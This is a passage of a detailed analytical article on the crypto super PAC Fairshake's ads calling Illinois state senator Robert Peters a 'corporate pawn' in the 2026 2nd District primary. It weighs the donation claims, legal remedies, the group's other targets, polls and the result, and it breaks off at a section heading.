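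| Hoan Huynh | House, 9th District | Yes | No | None listed |
| Juliana Stratton | US Senate | Had no vote | No | More than $10 million |

Fairshake left the others alone even though it had the money to oppose them. White put the crypto groups' total spending in the Illinois primaries at $14.2 million, less than 6 percent of what they had on hand. They spent $12.8 million of that total opposing Stratton and Ford or supporting their opponents, and the remaining $1.4 million on the ads against Peters and support for Bean and Budzinski.

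Preston is the closest comparison to Peters. He was running for the same seat and also voted for the bill both times. He had not co-sponsored it, but co-sponsorship does not explain Fairshake's choice of targets either. Simmons was a co-sponsor and Fairshake did not target him, while Ford was not a co-sponsor and faced about three times as much spending as Peters. Stratton, the largest target, could not vote on the bill, but as lieutenant governor she belonged to the administration that had lobbied for it.

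More likely, Fairshake used the law to identify candidates it expected to oppose the industry in Congress, then decided where spending was worthwhile. Peters was one of three leading candidates in his race, and the other two had A grades. Preston was not among the leaders. Ford also had a prominent rival with an A, Melissa Conyears-Ervin. This is an inference from the pattern, and it fits the 2nd and 7th Districts better than the 9th, where Fairshake's reported statement does not explain why it stayed out. Peters's vote probably made him a potential target, but other supporters of the law faced no Fairshake ads in their primaries.

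### The other motives Peters alleges

Peters believes that his work on artificial intelligence and his support for Palestinian rights also made him a target. He told WILL that he had served on a task force that made recommendations on regulating AI. He gave this as a reason for all the outside spending in the race, which he attributed to three super PACs that did not want to be "held accountable".

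There is little evidence that Peters's work on AI was held against him. Peters did not describe the task force's proposals or his own part in it, and Brown credits Ford with supporting legislation on both AI and crypto, but Peters only with supporting crypto rules. Peters's work on AI could have given Think Big a reason to prefer another candidate, but Jackson's public praise of AI is enough to explain its choice. Think Big's network and Fairshake share a major donor, so they may have shared a hostility to Peters, but Fairshake's reported statement was only about crypto.

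The AI industry was also divided over the race. Brown reports that Jobs and Democracy PAC, funded by the AI company Anthropic, which favors some safety regulation, spent about $1 million against Jackson. That would be in addition to the $7.1 million in outside spending counted earlier. If the figure is right, the PAC spent more attacking Jackson, one of Peters's main rivals, than Fairshake spent attacking Peters.

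Peters's position on Israel is a more plausible motive, but for AIPAC. He accused Israel of genocide, which gave AIPAC an obvious reason to prefer Miller, and its super PAC helped to fund the outside support for her. The "corporate pawn" mailers came from Fairshake, however, and AIPAC's motive does not connect them to Peters's views on Gaza.

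## Peters's answer, and whether the charge was fair

Fairshake's mail called Peters a "corporate pawn" and said he was "bankrolled by special interests", The Intercept reported. Semafor found that he had accepted the donations the mail cited, "nearly $140,000" in "corporate money" and a gift from a "hedge fund executive", but did not say who gave them, when, or to which of his campaigns. Those details matter because Peters had raised money under different rules as a state senator and then as a candidate for Congress.

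The television ads evidently made the same accusation as the mail, but they may not have used the word "pawn". The Intercept and Semafor both quoted from the mail, and Fairshake's FEC filings list the purpose and cost of its purchases but not the text of the ads. David Weigel, who covered the race for Semafor, told WILL that the ads presented Peters as corrupt and "bought by corporations". The station's host half remembered the phrase as "corporate shill", and Peters did not correct him.

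### What Peters said

Peters told Semafor that the mail was "kind of insulting — not just to me, but to the voters". He told WBEZ that the industry was using "misinformation" to persuade people that a candidate backed by Sanders was "somehow beholden to corporations". The Intercept quoted him as saying that the mailer was "paid for by Trump's top donors" and that they wanted a "lapdog" in the seat.

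Peters did not dispute the $140,000 in any of these answers. He relied mainly on his endorsements and his years as an organizer. The support of Sanders and Warren is good evidence of how he would have voted in Congress, since both have long opposed corporate influence, but it doesn't show who had given him money.

Peters addressed the money more directly after the primary. "I took no corporate money," he told WILL, adding that his funding had come entirely from grassroots donors who gave $15 to $20.

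Small donors did give his campaign a strong start. It raised more than $175,000 from more than 3,000 people in its first 72 hours, or about $58 a person, according to Rich Miller's *Sen. Peters reports good haul in first 72 hours* (2025), a post on the Illinois politics site Capitol Fax.

"Entirely" was an exaggeration, though, because small donors cannot have paid for the whole campaign. Peters told WILL that he had received 30,000 contributions averaging under $21, which come to less than $630,000, but Ballotpedia puts his receipts through 25 February at $1,130,677. The other $500,000 or so must have come in larger amounts or from sources he left out of the average. Some of it may have come from wealthier individuals or unions, so the gap does not show that he took corporate money.

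Before the first mailer went out, Peters had also publicly promised to reject money from corporate PACs, the committees through which a company's employees or owners give limited sums to federal candidates. On 10 February, End Citizens United (2026), a group that campaigns against big money in politics, endorsed him and announced that he had joined its Unrig Washington campaign, which requires candidates to reject such money. They must also commit to ending "dark money" (political spending whose original donors stay hidden) and support a ban on stock trading by members of Congress.

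As the group describes it, the pledge does not cover personal checks from company executives or gifts to a candidate's earlier state campaigns. Illinois politicians have argued before about what such promises cover. Illinois Public Media's *Londrigan, Davis Differ On Views Of PAC Money* describes one such dispute in the 13th District, where Betsy Dirksen Londrigan had promised to take no corporate PAC money. Her opponent, Representative Rodney Davis, said she was breaking the promise by accepting help from the Democratic Party's House campaign committee, which took money from PACs. Londrigan replied that she could answer only for what her own campaign accepted.

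### State money and federal money

Federal law bars corporations and unions from giving their own funds to candidates for Congress, so they can contribute only through PACs. When Peters promised to refuse corporate PAC money, he gave up the only legal way for a company to contribute to his House campaign.

Illinois allows companies to give directly to candidates for state office. A notice for another Illinois campaign on the donation platform Anedot lists limits of $10,000 per election cycle from a corporation, union or association and $5,000 from an individual, but the current limits are higher because the state adjusts them for inflation. Companies often give much less than the maximum. ADM's *2024 Q2 corporate contributions*, a disclosure by the food-processing company, lists $1,000 for state senator Doris Turner's campaign fund and $500 for state representative Ryan Spain's.

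FEC rules forbid a candidate to transfer money from a state campaign fund to a federal one, so Peters could not use what companies had given him as a state senator to pay for his House campaign. His *Statement of Candidacy* (Peters, 2025) designated a new committee, Robert Peters for Congress, on the day he entered the race. He could still spend the state money on state politics. His state fund gave $15,000 to Karina Villa, another state senator, in February and early March 2026, while Fairshake was attacking him.

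### Tracing the $140,000

Peters did take money from companies as a state senator. Transparency USA's *Robert Peters*, a page on a campaign-finance database, lists $46,747 in contributions to his state fund for 2025 and 2026. The 25 largest entries total $43,297. About $27,000 of that came from unions, including $5,000 each from an ironworkers' local and the California Nurses Association's PAC.

Four companies gave a total of $4,000: Ben Lazare Consulting, David Ormsby Inc., GR Consulting and the law firm Kasper & Nottage. Groups representing hospitals, building owners and trial lawyers gave $1,000 each. The last company gift came on 2 May 2025, 11 days before Peters opened his House campaign. His statement that he "took no corporate money" is therefore true only if it refers to that campaign, which he and the WILL host were discussing.

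But these gifts account for very little of Fairshake's figure. All the contributions to the state fund in 2025 and 2026 total only a third of $140,000, and most came from unions. If Fairshake was counting company gifts to Peters's state campaigns, nearly all of them must date from 2024 or earlier.

The state's records should make it possible to check Fairshake's total. Committees must itemize contributions of more than $150, according to Illinois Sunshine, a public database built from State Board of Elections filings, so anyone could add up the company gifts from those years. The result would depend on whether "corporate" covers only companies or also trade associations and their PACs. Fairshake declined to comment to Semafor or The Intercept, and neither outlet published a breakdown.

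The $140,000 is much less likely to have gone to the House campaign. With a primary limit of $5,000 per PAC, at least 28 corporate PACs would have had to contribute, and Peters had promised to refuse their money. Fairshake may instead have counted personal contributions from people who work for corporations. Campaign-finance researchers often group donations by employer, but calling such gifts "corporate money" would mislead most readers.

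The hedge fund executive is also unidentified. If that gift went to the House campaign, it could have been at most $7,000, the combined limit for the primary and general elections. That would be about 0.6 percent of what Peters had raised by 25 February.

The table below compares $140,000 with what Peters raised in each period. The percentages are slightly too high, because the mailer said "nearly".

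| Campaign fund | Amount raised | $140,000 as a share |
|---|---|---|
| State Senate, 2020 election | $557,689 | 25% |
| State Senate, 2022 election | $174,996 | 80% |
| State Senate, 2024 election | $401,340 | 35% |
| State fund, 2025–26 | $46,747 | More than the total |
| All state money | $1,180,772 | 12% |
| US House, to 25 February 2026 | $1,130,677 | 12% |
| State and House money together | $2,311,449 | 6% |

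The most plausible comparison is with all of Peters's state campaign money. Corporate donors supplied about an eighth of it, or a larger share if Fairshake's total covers only one or two elections. A voter who read the mailer during the congressional race could easily have assumed that the $140,000 was paying for that race, but it probably was not.

### Whether "pawn" follows from the donations

There is a reasonable case for asking about the money. Peters ran unopposed in both the primary and the general election in 2022 and 2024, but still raised $401,340 for the 2024 race. Donors who give to a candidate with no opponent are not helping him win, and many probably want goodwill or access. Peters was in a position to help businesses, since the Illinois General Assembly lists him as a member of the committees on revenue, transportation, and energy and public utilities.

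Peters also drew conclusions from other people's donors, so he can hardly object when someone brings up his own. The Chicagoland Journal's *Robert Peters Urges Donna Miller to Return Contributions From Trump-Linked Donors* reported that he wanted Miller to give back nearly $40,000, about 2 percent of what she had raised by 25 February. Semafor reported that he asked on Facebook whether her early silence on the war with Iran was a payoff to AIPAC's affiliate.

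But "corporate pawn" means that companies controlled what Peters did, and a list of contributions cannot establish that, because donors often support politicians who already agree with them. To show control, Fairshake would have needed something like a vote that helped a donor and went against Peters's earlier position. The passages reporters quoted from the mail do not mention any vote.

The claim that Peters was "bankrolled by special interests" is easier to defend if unions count as special interests, because they supplied more than half of the money in his state fund in 2025 and 2026. But most readers of a mailer about a "corporate pawn" would not have thought of unions of ironworkers and nurses.

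### How he voted

Nobody can compare Peters's votes with the interests of the donors behind the $140,000 until those donors are known. His public record is mostly evidence against the charge. He voted to raise the minimum wage, and he backed the Healthcare Protection Act, which restricted health insurers. The Illinois Senate Democrats list him as one of three senators who called for closing corporate tax loopholes.

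This evidence has limits, because a law that costs one industry money may help another. Hospitals can benefit when insurers have less power to delay treatment, and the Illinois Hospital Association's PAC gave Peters $1,000 in May 2025. That gift came after the healthcare law had passed and was too small to prove much. Among his known donors, organized labor matches his positions most closely. He chaired the Labor Committee and promised to fight in Congress for the PRO Act, a bill that would make it easier to form unions. But the unions may simply have been supporting someone who already agreed with them.

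Fairshake's stated reason for opposing Peters also undercuts the "corporate pawn" label. The group complained to Politico, in effect, that he had regulated companies too much (quoted on Capitol Fax by Miller and Miller, 2026).

The mailer's figures were probably accurate, but the available evidence does not support its conclusion. Peters was justified in calling the overall message misleading, but he had accepted the donations, and the $140,000 figure itself was not "misinformation".

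### What a candidate can do about such an ad

A lawsuit by Peters would have had little chance. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the US Supreme Court held that a public official suing for defamation must prove "actual malice", meaning that the speaker knew the statement was false or seriously doubted it. The Court later applied the same rule to candidates. Peters could not have proved actual malice over donations he had accepted.

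The word "pawn" would not have helped him much either, because a defamation claim needs a statement that can be proven false. In *Greenbelt Cooperative Publishing Association v. Bresler* (1970), a newspaper had reported that people at public meetings called a developer's negotiating tactics "blackmail". The Supreme Court ruled that readers would have understood the word as strong criticism, not as an accusation of a crime. A court would probably treat "corporate pawn" the same way. Peters could have argued that the mailer used true figures to imply something false, such as that companies were funding his House campaign, but he would still have had to prove that Fairshake knew the implication was false or recklessly ignored the truth.

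Even a strong case would have moved too slowly to stop the ads before the primary. Fairshake reported its television purchase 19 days before the vote, and courts almost never block political speech before a trial. The FEC could not have intervened because it does not judge whether ads are true.

A complaint to the television stations can work faster. Commercial stations must give federal candidates reasonable access to airtime and may not censor what a candidate says in an ad. Because of that ban on censorship, the Supreme Court ruled in 1959 that people cannot sue stations for defamation over a candidate's words. Outside groups have no right to airtime, so a station may reject a super PAC's ad and can be sued for running one.

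Governor JB Pritzker's lawyers used this difference in 2022, when a conservative PAC ran an ad in which Beverly Miles, a former candidate for governor, said Pritzker had fired her from a state job. The lawyers told stations they did not have to carry the ad, so "your station bears responsibility for its content", according to Cook County Record's *Pritzker threatens to sue TV stations that air political ad*. Capitol Fax's *Campaign notebook* (2022) reported that WGN and NBC stations pulled the ad.

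A station is more likely to act when an ad contains a specific false statement. Fairshake's critics could question what the $140,000 meant, but a station that checked would have found that Peters had accepted the donations. Peters also couldn't have stopped the four mailings this way, because they didn't depend on a broadcaster. And a group can replace an ad that stations take down. After stations in Wisconsin took down a Republican super PAC's ad about Senator Tammy Baldwin, her spokeswoman called its replacement "just as false", according to the Democratic Party of Wisconsin's *Hovde dark money allies forced to take down false attack ad*.

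Ford sent Fairshake a cease-and-desist letter over its ads against him. When WILL asked Peters how he had responded to the ads against him, Peters said his campaign had used the money it had to reach voters and had tried to get the press interested, but he did not mention a legal demand.

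## Why a crypto group's ads talked about corporate money

Fairshake opposed Peters over crypto regulation but attacked him over corporate donations. Axios reported that none of the group's Illinois ads mentioned cryptocurrency. Fairshake declined to comment to Semafor and The Intercept and did not respond to Axios, WBEZ or Fortune (2026). The explanations therefore come from journalists, critics and Peters, who are inferring a motive from the ads.

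In Semafor's account of the Illinois races, David Weigel called the practice "bizarro-world branding", after the backward planet in the Superman comics. He used the phrase for ads, funded by crypto, AI and AIPAC money, that give candidates an image opposite to their record. It describes the mail against Peters well, but it fits some of Fairshake's other ads less closely.

### Fairshake's other targets

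Fairshake had made nearly the same accusation two years earlier against Katie Porter, a progressive California congresswoman running for the US Senate. CoinDesk's *Crypto Political Group Fairshake Targets California Senate Candidate Katie Porter* (2024) quotes a statement in which the group did not mention crypto but said that, "despite her claims", Porter had taken "campaign cash from the big banks, big pharma, and big oil".

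Porter's spokeswoman, Lindsay Reilly, called the effort a "scheme to mislead voters" and blamed "billionaires and corporate special interests". In the reply CoinDesk quoted, she did not deny that Porter had received the money. As with Peters, whether the charge is accurate depends on whether gifts from an industry's employees count, and Fairshake did not say in its statement whether it counted them.

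The ads against La Shawn Ford, the state representative running in the 7th District, were about an old criminal case. In 2012, federal prosecutors indicted him on 17 felony counts in a bank fraud case. They dropped all 17 in 2014, WBEZ reported, and Ford pleaded guilty to one misdemeanor tax charge and received probation. According to The Intercept, one Fairshake television ad highlighted the 17 counts but left out how the case ended.

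On 10 March Ford's lawyer, Joseph Reyna, sent Fairshake a three-page cease-and-desist letter, which also addressed two Chicago television stations that had broadcast the ad. The local newspaper Forest Park Review reported that Reyna disputed these claims:

- that Ford had been involved in "a pattern of corruption"
- that he had been tried on, convicted of or pleaded guilty to 17 federal felony counts of fraud
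- that he had used his position to hide fraud and self-dealing
- that he had filed a resolution in the legislature to stop colleagues from talking to the press

Reyna asked Fairshake to confirm in writing that it would stop, and warned that otherwise "actual malice will be inferred". Courts do not infer actual malice just because the target of an ad objects to it, though such a letter can later help prove that a group knew about an error. Ford told WBEZ that Fairshake had not answered.

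Ford said the ads claimed he had been convicted of bank fraud, while Forest Park Review wrote more cautiously that they suggested it. If Fairshake only cited the indictment, its statement was true, but viewers could still have concluded that Ford was a convicted felon. His legal trouble was real, since he had pleaded guilty to a tax offense, but Fairshake left out the most important fact, that he was not convicted of bank fraud.

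Axios reported that Fairshake also ran a commercial linking Juliana Stratton, the lieutenant governor and Senate candidate, to Michael Madigan, the former speaker of the Illinois House. A jury had convicted Madigan of corruption. Stratton had served in the House while he was speaker, but that is not evidence that she took part in his crimes.

It is less clear who ran all the material tying Stratton to Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that carries out deportations. The Washington Examiner's *Crypto cash floods Illinois Senate race as super PACs escalate attacks* reports that Fairshake ran ads alleging that a group supporting her had accepted money from an ICE contractor. But a listener who called WILL remembered getting at least five mailers in effect accusing Stratton of taking ICE funding, and thought the sender was called something like "Progressive Values Illinois".

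Both accounts may be right, since Fairshake could have run ads about the contractor while another group mailed a cruder version. Neither the caller nor Weigel, who was on the same program, said who had financed Progressive Values Illinois, so there is no good reason to count its mailers as Fairshake's.

Weigel explained that an organization of lieutenant governors had taken money from a private prison company that worked for ICE, and had then tried to give the money to charity. So there was some basis for the narrower claim about a group that supported Stratton, but not for the claim that ICE was funding her.

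In August 2026 Fairshake ran ads against Oliver Gilbert, a Florida Democrat running for the House seat of retiring Representative Frederica Wilson. Citation Needed lists $2,056,911 in crypto spending against him and none for or against Kendrick Meek Jr., another Democrat in the race. As in Peters's district, the group opposed one candidate without paying to promote a rival. Its spokesperson defended the ads against Gilbert as factual. That defense would also apply to the donations cited in the mail against Peters, but not to the mail's conclusion about them.

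| Target | Charge | Accuracy | Crypto mentioned? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Porter, 2024 | Took money from banks, drug companies and oil companies | Depends on whether employees' gifts count | Not in Fairshake's statement |
| Peters, 2026 | Was a "corporate pawn" | Real donations, unsupported conclusion | No |
| Ford, 2026 | Fraud and corruption | Real indictment, but prosecutors dropped every count | No |
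| Stratton, 2026 | Had ties to Madigan | Served in the House under him, which does not implicate her in his crimes | No |
| Stratton, 2026 | Had help from a group that took an ICE contractor's money | Real money, with an indirect connection to her | No |

Fairshake attacked the integrity of all these candidates without mentioning crypto, but its ads did not always claim the opposite of a candidate's record. Porter and Peters had built their careers on opposing corporate power, and the ads accused them of serving it. The ads against Ford exaggerated an existing embarrassment. The Madigan ad used a common tactic in Illinois, where opponents had tried for years to tie Democrats to the speaker.

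### Choosing a message for the audience

Weigel argues that super PACs campaign on "what their strategists believe will play with Democratic primary voters", regardless of what their funders want to achieve. He compared the ads to cordyceps, a parasitic fungus that takes over its host, and said the groups were copying the Democratic Party's message in order to destroy it. Michael Kang, a law professor at Northwestern University, similarly told Axios that people with money want a political outcome and are "willing to run ads on whatever they need to" to get it.

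Interest groups were running ads about subjects other than their own before the crypto industry took an interest in elections. Weigel told WILL that when pro-Israel money helped defeat Nina Turner, a former Sanders campaign leader, in a 2021 Ohio congressional primary, the ads presented her as disloyal to Joe Biden, who was then popular with Democrats, rather than as anti-Israel.

If strategists choose the message to suit the voters, the same funders should use a different message in a Republican primary. Leading the Future, the AI industry's network, provides that comparison. Its Republican arm, American Mission, promoted the Texas congressional candidate Chris Gober in an ad as a "Trump conservative" and a "MAGA warrior", according to The Texas Tribune (2026). The ad did not explicitly mention AI, and came closest when it cited his support for investing in technology in Texas to "defeat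 China".

The network praised a Trump loyalist in Texas, but in Illinois its Democratic arm, Think Big, spent more than $1 million supporting Melissa Bean, a former congresswoman once nicknamed "Wall Street's favorite Democrat". According to The New Republic's *In Illinois, a Deluge of Corporate PAC Ads Sold Populism*, Think Big's ads credited her with challenging Wall Street banks and championing the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, an agency closely associated with Elizabeth Warren.

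This evidence is about the AI industry's ads, and Fairshake is a separate committee. But the two networks share a large donor and a senior strategist, so it is reasonable to expect similar methods.

Weigel's account also helps explain why the attacks differed between candidates. Ford had once been indicted, and Stratton had served under Madigan. Peters had no comparable scandal, but he had accepted corporate money for his state campaigns and was now promising to "take on the billionaires". Attacking his donors also challenged his main argument for being elected. Fairshake's consultants would have had reason to use this attack even if crypto had been popular.

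Democratic candidates were already making the same kind of accusation against each other, so Fairshake did not have to invent a new line of attack for these primaries. Stratton's spokeswoman, Allison Janowski, said that Raja Krishnamoorthi, Stratton's rival for the Senate nomination, had filled his campaign account with money from "corporate PACs, MAGA allies, Trump advisers, and ICE contractors".

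### Whether crypto was a liability

Peters believes Fairshake avoided the subject of crypto because voters dislike the industry. "Crypto is not well-liked, particularly in the working-class Black community," he told WBEZ. He told WILL that the people behind the ads knew this and so used "the language of the progressive movement" against him.

The survey that Mark Walker cited in the state Senate gives this some support, since it found that few Illinois consumers trusted crypto. But it covered consumers in general, and Peters was talking about Black working-class voters, most of whom would have been choosing among Democrats. A person can also distrust crypto as an investment without caring how a legislator voted on it.

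Stratton's campaign evidently thought that crypto money would hurt a candidate who benefited from it. On 3 March she posted that Krishnamoorthi's "MAGA-backed crypto bros" were spending $7 million to stop her. Stand With Crypto then gave her an F and listed her as "strongly against crypto", and White noted that the post was the group's only evidence. Her strategists had a direct interest in predicting voters' reactions correctly, though they might have been wrong.

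AIPAC had a much clearer reason than the crypto group to hide its funding of ads. Weigel told WILL that in a recent NBC poll, about 57 percent of Democrats had a negative opinion of Israel and 13 percent had a positive one. He said several campaigns had found that a connection to AIPAC was very unpopular. AIPAC's super PAC paid for ads through new committees, and voters could not identify the committees' donors until after the primary.

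Fairshake advertised under its own name. If its strategists had thought crypto was as damaging as AIPAC, they could have set up a new committee too. This is only weak evidence against the strongest version of Peters's claim, because few voters would have connected the name "Fairshake" with cryptocurrency.

Crypto may also have been unimportant to most voters, which would have been reason enough to leave it out. An ad that criticized Peters for voting to regulate exchanges would have had to explain the law and persuade people that it was bad for them, and many might have concluded instead that he had protected their money. Weigel made a related point on WILL, saying that nobody can tell how much the public supports the rules the industry wants, because the industry never asks for that support in its ads.

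The Gober ad suggests that a sponsor may leave its own issue out of an ad just because voters are indifferent to it. American Mission left AI out of its message to Republicans too, so hostility among Democrats does not always explain the omission.

Fairshake may have had little crypto-related material to use against some of its targets. CoinDesk noted that Porter had criticized the energy used in crypto mining but was not otherwise among the industry's more outspoken critics. Stratton had never voted on a crypto bill. This explanation does not work for Peters or Ford, who had both voted for SB 1797. Fairshake could have cited that vote if it had thought doing so would reduce their support.

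At least one crypto-backed group has campaigned on something closer to its real concern. CoinDesk reported that the Cedar Innovation Foundation, whose backers had not identified themselves, paid for ads in Ohio in the 2024 cycle demanding that Senator Sherrod Brown stand up to Gary Gensler, then chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission and a frequent opponent of the industry. Brown chaired the Senate Banking Committee, which was holding up crypto legislation. Ohio had voted for Trump twice by then, so an attack on a regulator appointed by Biden might have worked better there than in a Chicago primary. This combination of anonymous donors and a fairly direct message was nearly the reverse of Fairshake's approach in Illinois.

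### Populism and anti-corruption politics

Citing the Illinois ads, The New Republic argued that corporate-funded groups copied progressive themes because those themes appeal to voters. It also cited North Carolina, where Jobs and Democracy PAC, the group funded by the AI company Anthropic, spent more than $1.6 million to help Representative Valerie Foushee. The group's ads praised her for fighting to make the very rich "pay their fair share".

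The argument is plausible as an account of what strategists believe, since they had a great deal of money at stake and groups with different aims chose similar messages. But strategists can misjudge voters, so their use of a theme doesn't prove that it worked. Weigel said that Stratton's campaign found the ICE attack had backfired in the areas outside Chicago where it ran, because it made her better known and Democrats did not believe that Governor JB Pritzker's lieutenant governor was on ICE's side. That was her own campaign's finding, so it may not be impartial.

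Fairshake's ads also only partly support a conclusion about economics. The attacks on Ford's indictment and Stratton's ties to Madigan had no populist content. Even the mail against Peters did not praise higher taxes on the rich or public health insurance. It appealed to voters' dislike of politicians who serve their donors, and a voter can share that dislike without supporting Peters's economic program. The ads are better evidence that strategists thought accusing a Democrat of corruption would hurt the candidate than that they thought populist policies would win.

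Jeff Hauser of the Revolving Door Project, which opposes corporate influence over government, was more worried about the consequences. He told The Intercept that the cynical use of an anti-corruption message "undermines the potential for success of a genuine anti-corruption politics". When a committee financed by three companies calls a Sanders supporter a corporate pawn, voters may decide that every candidate is bought and pay less attention when someone makes the same charge with good evidence.

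Hauser offered no evidence that this had happened, and the 9th District is a counterexample. At a forum in February, a moderator asked the candidates there whether they took money from Trump donors, and only Laura Fine held up a green "yes" sign. Daniel Biss, the mayor of Evanston, circulated the clip, and Semafor reported that it drove down her numbers. So a charge about donors could still persuade people in the month Fairshake was using one against Peters. However, local coverage of outside spending was unusually thorough in the 9th District's suburbs, and Peters complained to WILL that his own district had received less attention.

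Weigel raised a different problem, writing that candidates were using up money and favors to portray their rivals as shills and that this was "shrinking the candidates themselves". Peters did some of this too, when he attacked Donna Miller over AIPAC's support for her.

### The case for Fairshake, and the groups that hid their donors

No rule requires a super PAC to campaign on the issue its donors care about. To keep a candidate out of Congress, it can tell voters anything accurate that might persuade them, and voters may care more about a candidate's donors than about the registration of crypto exchanges. "There's nothing wrong with interest groups getting involved in politics," Alisa Kaplan of Reform for Illinois, which tracks campaign money, told WBEZ. She objected to groups with so much money that they drown out everyone else.

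Campaign donations are a legitimate subject for an ad. Federal and state laws make them public so that voters can take them into account. Weigel gave the example of a candidate who receives money from many people in the pharmaceutical industry. A voter can fairly conclude that the candidate has a good relationship with that industry.

Fairshake also put its name on its commercials and told Politico that it objected to state crypto rules, so it was open with the press about its role and motive. The candidates who complained about super PACs often had help from them. Krishnamoorthi pointed out to Semafor that Stratton had started the race with "four or five" on her side. Pritzker had put at least $5 million into one of them.

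Elect Chicago Women, one of the AIPAC-funded groups, was much harder to identify. Weigel said its website dated from January and consisted of generic text about the importance of electing women. The group became Bean's biggest outside supporter in the 8th District. Her opponent Junaid Ahmed said of AIPAC, "You're so toxic," and called the use of such a name "fraud".

The New Republic reported that another group, Chicago Progressive Partnership, tried to split the progressive vote in the 9th District with ads promoting Bushra Amiwala, a progressive with little chance of winning. Amiwala denounced the ads.

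Fairshake's main donors were already on record. The New Republic wrote that "dark-money groups" in these races had carefully obscured their identity, which was true of the AIPAC-funded committees but not of Fairshake.

But disclosure only shows who paid. Fairshake was asking voters to judge Peters by his corporate money, when three companies had supplied nearly all of its own new money. Fairshake was entitled to make that argument, but it applied far more to Fairshake than to Peters.

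### What would settle the motive

Fairshake's polling would be the best evidence of why its ads talked about corporate money. Before an expensive campaign, consultants often read voters several possible attacks and ask whether each would make them less likely to support the candidate. If Fairshake tested Peters's vote on SB 1797 and found that it made voters like him more, Peters's explanation would be largely right. If voters did not react to the vote, crypto was probably just a weak subject. If the group never tested the vote, its consultants may have ruled out crypto from the start, as one would expect from Weigel's account.

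Peters told WILL that his opponents had seen in polling that he gained support when voters heard from him. He did not describe the poll or give any figures. His claim is more about why they spent money against him than why they chose this message.

The people who produced the ads could also explain the decision. Fairshake's FEC filing of 25 February names Kinetic Campaigns as the firm behind a mailing against Peters and a $38,929.67 mailing against Ford. The firm's staff may know which other messages Fairshake considered and whether the consultants or the committee chose the final ones.

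Vlasto could also address how the crypto and AI groups divided their work. White writes that Vlasto and another operative, Chris Lehane, were running operations for both networks. In the 2nd District, AI money supported Jackson while crypto money opposed Peters, and White argues that the split "masked the true scale of tech industry money" in the race. The split did make the total harder to see, but the spending reports don't show whether anyone intended that, because they would look the same if each network had made its own decision. Planning documents or testimony could show whether it was deliberate.

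A lawsuit could make some of this material public. In a letter, Reyna told Fairshake to preserve all documents and electronic data that might be relevant to a case by Ford, which could include drafts of the ads and messages between the committee and its consultants. Those records would mainly concern Ford, but the same firm handled mail against both men. The letter did not oblige Fairshake to hand anything over, and in FEC reports a committee has to disclose only what it bought, from whom and for how much.

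## How the race ended and whether the ads changed it

Peters finished 23,544 votes behind Donna Miller in the final totals, which the State Board of Elections released in April and Shaw Local published in *Will County's official March 2026 primary election results* (2026).

| Candidate | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Donna Miller | 34,034 | 40.4% |
| Jesse Jackson Jr. | 24,321 | 28.9% |
| Robert Peters | 10,490 | 12.4% |
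| Yumeka Brown | 8,534 | 10.1% |
| Willie Preston | 2,463 | 2.9% |
| Five others and a write-in | 4,455 | 5.3% |
| **Total** | **84,297** | **100%** |

Some early reports put Peters lower than his final result. Heartland Signal wrote on election night that Brown was on course to finish third. A partial count of 77,198 votes in Ballotpedia's *Illinois' 2nd Congressional District election, 2026 (March 17 Democratic primary)* has Peters third, but with 11.9 percent. He won about 18 percent of the roughly 7,100 votes counted later. Many of those were probably mail ballots, which Illinois accepts after election day if voters mail them in time.

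Miller won the general election on 3 November with 164,725 votes, or 73 percent, to 60,503 for the Republican, Mike Noack. She takes office in January 2027.

Peters conceded on primary night and is still a state senator. He said he would stay active in political organizing, according to The Chicagoland Journal. He later told WILL that Democrats should "attack money in politics" when they regain power and should discuss ranked-choice voting.

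### What Peters and White say about the ads

When WILL's host asked how influential the ads had been, Peters said "pretty influential". He said they stopped him from winning support beyond his base and scared off people who might have paid for a reply. Progressive donors have limited money, he said, and the sight of crypto, AI and AIPAC money coming into a working-class district "frightens them".

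White thinks Fairshake paid for a result it would probably have got anyway. She counts Peters's defeat among the crypto groups' only victories in Illinois and calls them all "outcomes that were already highly likely". She notes that Peters "had been polling in third place".

These accounts are at least partly compatible. The ads could have reduced Peters's votes and donations without being the reason he lost the nomination, and White does not deny that they hurt him.

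His fundraising totals provide a partial check on his claim about donors. He had raised $1,130,677 by 25 February, the day before Fairshake reported its television purchase. The Chicagoland Journal put his total at more than $1.3 million when he conceded. If that total is right, he raised about $170,000 in the last three weeks, or $8,500 a day, roughly twice his average since May.

Campaigns usually raise more as an election approaches, so Peters may still have raised less than he otherwise would have. But donations kept coming in, and his allies kept spending. Two of them, the Working Families Party's PAC and People's Action Power, reported $142,500 in ads for him after 26 February.

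### The polls

Only two polls of the race seem to have become public, and both came from Peters's rivals. Jackson's exploratory committee commissioned the first from Lester & Associates, which interviewed 500 registered and likely Democratic primary voters by telephone on 21–24 July 2025. Suburban Chicagoland published the committee's announcement in *Friends of Jesse Jackson Jr for Congress 2026 exploratory committee launches outreach* (2025).

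Miller's campaign released the second poll, for which Global Strategy Group surveyed 400 likely primary voters on 1–3 December 2025. The margin of error was 4.9 points. Rich Miller and Isabel Miller (2026) reproduced the campaign's summary a month later in *Polls*, a page of posts on Capitol Fax.

| Candidate | July 2025 | December 2025 | December, without undecided voters | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
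| Jackson | 21% | 24% | 43% | 28.9% |
| Miller | 10% | 9% | 16% | 40.4% |
| Brown | 11% | 9% | 16% | 10.1% |
| Preston | 3% | 6% | 11% | 2.9% |
| Peters | 4% | 5% | 9% | 12.4% |
| Undecided | 43% | 44% | | |

Both polls predate the ads by more than two months, and the only later figure is the election result. Without a poll from early February and another from March, there is no direct way to measure how Peters's support changed while the ads ran.

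Campaigns tend to publish polls that make them look good, but two rivals using different firms got nearly the same figure for Peters. Leaders We Deserve, a PAC that backs young progressives and supported Peters, also said he could not win, citing two polls that it helped pay for but has not published.

Neither public poll put Peters in third place, where White said he was. He was fourth in July and fifth in December, although only a few points separated the candidates below Jackson. White did not name a poll. She may have seen a private one or been reflecting the general view by March that the race had three leading candidates. The public polls strengthen her main point, because they put Peters lower than third.

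The polls also provide little evidence that the ads stopped Peters from gaining any support. About 9 percent of decided voters chose him in December, and he finished with 12.4 percent in March. Only he and Miller finished with a larger share than they had among those decided voters. However, the sample was so small that chance alone could explain a rise of that size. Peters may also have risen above 12.4 percent by mid-February and then fallen back.

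The December poll suggests that voters were open to persuasion. Nearly half were undecided, and most had not heard of any candidate except Jackson. An attack that reached those voters in February could have been the first thing they learned about Peters.

### How many votes would have had to move

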